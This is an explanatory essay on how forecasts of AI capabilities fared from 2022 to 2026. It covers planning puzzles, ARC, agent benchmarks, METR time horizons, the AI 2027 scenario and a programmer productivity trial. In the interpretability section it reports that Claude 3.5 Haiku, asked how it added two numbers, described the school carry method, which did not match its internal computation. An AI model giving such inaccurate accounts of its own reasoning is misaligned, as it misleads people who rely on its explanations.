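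Some people who accepted LeCun's argument thought that teaching models to recover from mistakes would require humans to correct an impossibly large number of them. Reinforcement learning made this unnecessary, because the model makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded when it recovers and reaches the right answer.

LeCun was right that errors can spread. Sato notes that a model's wrong statement often harms its later reasoning, and Dziri and colleagues found that errors carried over from earlier steps were usually more common than new ones. But LeCun was wrong that models producing one token at a time were doomed. Current models still work this way and solve much longer problems than the models of 2023. He has continued to make the argument, including in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown reported by The Decoder.

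### How models add numbers

When GPT-3 learned to add, nobody knew how it did it. Researchers have since found parts of the answer through interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a trained model. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112. They found that the model represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations.

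In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the usual school method of carrying the 1.

These two studies show that a model trained to predict text can learn a method of calculation rather than just a list of answers. But they explained an ability that models were already known to have, since GPT-3 had added three-digit numbers five years earlier.

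Nanda and colleagues came closest to seeing an ability before it appeared in test scores. Their model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums, then improved suddenly. They measured how much of the rotation method was present inside the model and saw it developing before the scores rose. However, they knew what to measure only because they had already studied the finished model.

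Researchers have used knowledge of how transformers work to make them better at longer calculations. According to Quanta Magazine, Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave a model extra information about the position of each digit. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without this information.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared models that learned to multiply with models that did not. With ordinary training, models of 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of products of four-digit numbers right. A model trained with written steps that were gradually removed got 100%. The researchers found that this model kept track of earlier partial results and used them for later digits. When they trained an ordinary model to predict the running total as well, it learned to multiply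 too.

Their work therefore led to a correct prediction about how to fix a failure. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* went further, saying that a model without a way to store and retrieve partial results keeps failing however large it becomes. Tests on models of up to 12 layers can't establish that, and the much larger models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* already do well on three-digit products without writing out any steps. The interpretability studies identified what particular models were missing, but did not predict which abilities larger models would gain or when.

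## 2022 to 2026: planning problems, logic puzzles and ARC

Hahn and LeCun argued from how transformers work. Other researchers tested language models on puzzles that most people can solve. When the models failed, these researchers concluded that the models lacked an ability that more training of the same kind would not provide. Later models solved many of the puzzles, and people disagreed about whether those models were still what the critics had meant by "language models".

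### Stacking blocks

In 2022 a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, released PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Most of its published scores come from Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI research. Blocks stand on a table or on top of one another, and the model must list the steps that produce a different arrangement. It may move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The standard set has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

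An updated version of *PlanBench* (2022) reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the tests, and calls language models "pretty ineffective" at this kind of reasoning "as of right now". That was a fair description of the models at the time. Kambhampati's group, which created the benchmark, also argued that language models were unlikely ever to plan well because they work by "approximate retrieval", which means recalling text that resembles the problem and adapting it.

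To test this, they disguised the problems. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so the model has to "attack" an object instead of picking up a block. A program that works out its moves from the rules does equally well on both versions. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version, in about a quarter of a second per problem. A model that recalls similar text does much worse on the disguised version, because the web has many worked examples about stacking blocks and very few about attacking objects. The gap between the two scores indicates how much a model depends on familiar wording.

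Odd wording could also confuse a model that does reason, as it might a person. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested this by giving GPT-4 the translation back into blocks. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems, against about 35% of the ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt. Of the older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary problems. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early version of the company's first reasoning model.

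| Wording | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 3.1 405B (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.0 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Disguised | 0.2 | 0.8 | 52.8 |

The disguised problems had been public for two years, and o1-preview could have seen them in training, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new disguise from random strings of characters. The model solved 37.3% of these problems, where earlier models had solved none. Its score was lower than on the first disguise, which suggests that familiarity had helped there, although the researchers had also changed the prompt format. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group's fuller study, reports a similar pattern on a second type of problem, with 94% correct in ordinary wording and 52% in disguise.

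The new model was still an unreliable planner. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete but impossible plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, while GPT-4 cost $1.80 and Fast Downward cost almost nothing. OpenAI seemed to have limited the length of the model's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

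Valmeekam and colleagues called the result "a quantum improvement" and revised their position, describing o1 as an "approximate reasoner" fundamentally different from earlier language models. They maintained that retrieval alone could not solve planning problems in general. Their forecast about the older models had held up for two years, across many new releases, but it did not indicate that a model from the same company would solve nearly all the ordinary problems in September 2024.

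### Kiwis and school mathematics

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used a similar method on school mathematics. They created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generating new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the drop was small for the strongest models. Scores also varied from one batch to another, even though the batches required the same reasoning.

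Adding an irrelevant remark had a larger effect. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by about 18% for o1-preview. The Apple researchers suggested that current models could not reason logically and were copying steps they had seen in training.

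Changing a name should make no difference to someone who understands a problem, so the first result is good evidence that weaker models relied partly on familiar text. The kiwi result is harder to interpret. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, and the researchers did not test people on the same problems. A model's mistakes are also weak evidence that it cannot reason at all if it still solves most of the altered problems. Current models correctly include the small kiwis in the total.

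### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 a group at Apple that included Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

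| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 9 | 511 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

Ordinary models often did better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both kinds failed completely above a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. The Apple researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

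Critics replied that some of the puzzles were impossible to answer. With 15 disks, listing all 32,767 moves would take well over 100,000 tokens, more than the models could produce in the tests. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' failure to find one as an error.

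*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including OpenAI's o3, achieved very high accuracy when they wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves. This shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. The test does not show that they could carry out hundreds of moves themselves.

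*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested the puzzles and found support for both sides. Models could solve very large River Crossing puzzles once the researchers used only solvable ones. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though the full list of moves fits easily within the output limit.

The Apple researchers also tested the suggestion that the failures came from randomness in how a model chooses each token. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it failed completely on puzzles with eight disks. With the randomness, it solved 18.2% of those puzzles and failed at nine disks. They concluded that randomness was not the main cause.

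Even so, the sudden collapse may come from small errors adding up over more moves, without any separate breakdown in reasoning. Adding one disk raises the number of moves from 255 to 511. If a model gets each move right 99.3% of the time, that cuts its chance of completing the puzzle from about 17% to about 3%. Removing the randomness from how the model chooses moves does not remove the errors, because its most probable next move can also be wrong.

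Output limits and unsolvable puzzles do not explain every failure. DeepSeek-R1 also failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. But the results were much weaker evidence of a limit on reasoning models in general than of limits in the particular models the researchers tested. By 2026, leading models could multiply nine-digit numbers, another task in which one early mistake makes the final answer wrong.

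### Taylor's twenty words

Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction was about a smaller puzzle, which was to write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. A person can start with "red red blue blue up up up down down down" and add ten different words. A language model can easily lose count because it writes the words in order and can't go back to change one.

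In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked as "False" the forecast that models would still fail something similar. This was strict, because the forecast did not say which tasks counted as similar, and a more lenient grader could have accepted a single failure as confirmation. GPT-5.2's mistake about whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s might have qualified, although the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

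### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each is supposed to have a different rule, so that remembering old puzzles does not help.

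Language models did very badly on ARC for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A program entered in a 2020 contest had already reached about 20% without a language model, by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

In June 2024 Chollet explained the failures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a "big interpolative memory" that stores many small programs and fetches the one that best fits a question. Larger models store more programs, but he thought they were no better at writing a new one for an unfamiliar problem. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but did not rule it out.

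Chollet also said in advance what he would accept as evidence against his view. He wanted to see many cases of a model adapting to a task that was new to it. A high score from a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would not count, because some of those puzzles would overlap with the test. This condition was reasonable but difficult to check, because companies rarely publish their training data.

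Some evidence already suggested that the score depended on how people used the models. The researcher Jack Cole had reached 35% with a very small language model by training it further on each test puzzle's examples before it answered. Without that step, Chollet said, the score would be 1% or 2%. Patel said two friends had spent the previous night trying prompts on Claude 3 Opus and reported 25% on the public puzzles.

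### The o3 result

Six months later, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept off the internet. Chollet had co-founded ARC Prize to run the contests. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%. If o3 counts as a language model, the result Chollet had doubted came in half the time.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost of the higher score at about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the cheaper setting and roughly $5 for a person. The o3 figures are estimates, since the model had no public price at the time, and they have changed a lot. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) recorded a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper run on a larger public set. ARC Prize later raised that estimate to $66,772.

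OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes these puzzles for training, but it had no version of o3 trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested.

Chollet changed his mind about what AI systems could do, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" and calling the model a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He did not consider it general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought the result supported his earlier argument, since giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced o3's ARC score.

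### Harder versions

In the same article, Chollet also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles then in preparation, even with a lot of computing power. He was right. The leading models scored about 3% when it was released in March 2025. The original puzzles became known as ARC-AGI-1. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small video games.

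| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% | 91.3% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the software around the model (December 2026) |

The contest on ARC-AGI-2 is stricter than an ordinary test, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24.0%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, told Patel in 2024 that he expected reaching 85% to take years, and it took two and a half. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an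 openly available language model. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another checks and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and Gemini correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta although the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that data raised its score. Chollet had warned about this problem before o3, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

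In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all the games. An AI that completes a level in ten times as many moves as a person earns only 1% for it, so a score near zero does not mean that a model made no progress. ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

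Part of the difficulty came from the test software. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its earlier reasoning between moves. With software that kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first level.

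The same question arose in September over GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the difference to the software. But the software used for the higher score included no instructions on how to play the games, and a person playing them can also remember earlier thoughts. The standard software is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the 99.9% score is a fairer measure of what Astra could do.

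Even the lower score was more than a hundred times the best score of any model six months earlier. ARC Prize had expected that an AI that could finish the games would still need many more moves than a person. With the software that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with that kind of software and 70.3% with the standard kind, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard kind, at 81.2%.

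ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. ARC-AGI-4, which the organisation plans to release in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Whether reasoning models are language models

Kambhampati's group and Chollet could both say that they had been right about language models, and that o1 and o3 were a different kind of system. Both had said that making pretrained models larger would not be enough, and the strongest support for this comes from models without the extra training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the newest models that answer without a chain of thought still did badly on the 2019 puzzles. This result also fits the theorems on what a transformer can compute without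 writing out steps.

The claim that reasoning models are a fundamentally different kind of system is weaker. Valmeekam and colleagues counted GPT-4 as an ordinary language model, although OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to fit it to human preferences. Reinforcement learning alone therefore cannot distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. Developers of reasoning models used much more of it, rewarded correct answers and let the models write for longer.

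Both critics also guessed that the new models searched through many possible chains of thought, as the game-playing program AlphaGo searches through possible moves. That would have been a larger change. OpenAI has not published o3's design, and o3 made either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the ARC tests. But DeepSeek-R1, whose design is public, is a transformer that produces one token at a time, like the models before it, and has no such search built in.

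Other forecasters did not make this distinction. Taylor counted the success of reasoning models as progress in language models, and therefore as evidence against the prediction. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models directly, so they could not explain a later success by saying they had meant only the older kind of model.

Kambhampati's group had earlier recommended pairing a language model with a separate program that checks its plans, and reported that this combination solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems. They had not predicted that training would let a model do so well without the checker. Chollet had told Patel that the answer would be a hybrid, in which a language model guides a search through possible programs. He later described o3 as a version of this idea, but acknowledged that its "programs" were chains of thought in ordinary language, which a computer cannot run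 and check.

In June 2024, Chollet and his opponents agreed that scaling alone would not be enough. Patel said friends of his expected developers to reward models for reasoning that led to correct answers. They thought this was fairly straightforward and would happen within a couple of years. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released o1-preview three months later.

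## 2025 to 2026: forecasts one year ahead for coding and computer-using agents

By early 2025, developers were using reasoning models to build agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, for example by running code or operating a computer, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Several organisations asked people how well agents would do within a year or two. Most questions required a numerical forecast for a fixed date.

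### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. The research organisation Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The group expected unusually fast progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the median forecast among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047.

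Four of the benchmarks test coding or computer use. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 0 matches the performance of the supplied code and 1 matches that of a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple jobs such as adding page numbers to a document. About a third of the respondents also gave 80% credible intervals.

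| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |

The RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right, although the result is one model's score on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, so the forecast was about 13 points too low. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable.

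The forecasters expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Epoch AI identified two likely causes of the underestimate from the few dozen written explanations. Some people had not extended the existing trend and wrote only that the tasks seemed hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking contests might attract unwelcome attention. This expectation would have lowered a forecast even from someone who judged the models' abilities correctly.

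The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding problems suit reasoning models, that companies train specifically to do well on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score stayed near 80%. The forecast was off by 7 points, while a forecast of no change from 71.7% would have been off by 9.

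Overall, these forecasts were much better than those in the 2021 contest, where both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The intervals in this survey were slightly too wide on three of the benchmarks and too narrow on Cybench. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

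The same people did worse on questions with less data to extrapolate from. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They put the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models at 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time.

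AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it closed on 25 January, and most questions concern values at the end of the year. The same post reports that two of the project's staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, came 41st and 16th out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

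### Measuring a time horizon

METR, the non-profit organisation that created RE-Bench, also measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR records how long people take over a large set of software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

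P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which can be much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A forecast of a model's time horizon therefore means little unless it specifies the success rate.

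Progress in 2025 disappointed some optimists. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was less than a third of that. The horizon was nevertheless doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

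METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models' time horizons. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure refers to 50% success, the horizon was already near Cotra's 80th percentile with a month to go, though below the later guess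 of 100 hours.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, however, could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the early part of the trend could have misled a forecaster.

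### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It repeats some questions to track how the same people change their minds.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the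 public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel had made a larger error a few months earlier, on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

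That jump is less dramatic because the benchmark is small. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 still gained four problems within weeks, when the experts had expected a gain of about one in a year.

The panel also underestimated two measures of AI use. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

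### When AI would match the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future* opens with a disagreement about when AI would match the superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. The institute fitted a straight line to the models' past scores and projected that they would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026.

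Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far favoured short-term topics with plenty of data. At the time, superforecasters still led the overall ranking and were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI entrant on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

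In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that parity was about six months away. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute replied with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By then, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had overtaken the superforecasters' median on market questions too. The straight-line forecast had put parity about four months too late, but it was much closer than Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years.

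The institute was right to say "likely", because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It also found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they perform equally well. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its result does not show that a single model has reached the same level.

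### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI agents take over programming and then AI research, and far exceed human abilities by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they already thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

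In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the group considered that a worse measure. New data had raised its estimate to about 75% by July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

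| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last actual figure in the table comes from Todd. The scenario overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, the same pattern as in the AI Digest survey's answers on SWE-bench. The scenario's descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. In it, agents sold as personal assistants struggle to find users, while specialised coding agents start to change programmers' work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

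The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. A graph published with the scenario showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The graph contained an error, and real progress was 66% as fast as its curve but 104% as fast as a typical run of the forecasting model behind it. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, one forum commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times that length in 2025. Mythos Preview passed three hours in April 2026, so even the faulty graph was wrong by only months.

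In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he had moved it to November 2027.

A larger surprise came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model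 had put the chance of this below 4%. The estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Company leaders' claims about 2025

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. It was wrong about programming in general, but Amodei had not said whose code he meant, and programmers at an AI company could reach 90% long before programmers elsewhere.

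Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. He did not say how to measure this, but he was wrong by any reasonable measure. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's tasks still failed about half of those that took a software engineer five hours. Nearly a year later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff had also asked models to design new tests of AI, and judged none of the designs useful.

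AI Forecast Ledger also lists as missed a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. That verdict is harsher, since many programmers were using coding agents by then and "join the workforce" has no agreed meaning. As of August 2026, the site had settled five predictions and counted one as correct. It selects "the loudest public predictions", so that one-in-five record is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

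### METR's trial with programmers

METR's most striking evidence that people were too optimistic about AI came from a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, it asked the programmers, as well as economists and machine-learning experts, how much time AI would save. The table converts their answers into speeds, where 1 means that AI makes no difference.

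| | Speed with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 1.61 |
| Programmers' forecast | 1.32 |
| Measured result | 0.84 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 1.25 |

Programmers in the trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Machine-learning experts predicted the result no more accurately than economists did. The trial was small and tested people on code they already knew thoroughly, where AI assistants are less useful, so it does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

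According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, METR's February 2026 update found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. Even a somewhat higher figure may be below what the experts had forecast for the much weaker tools of early 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates.

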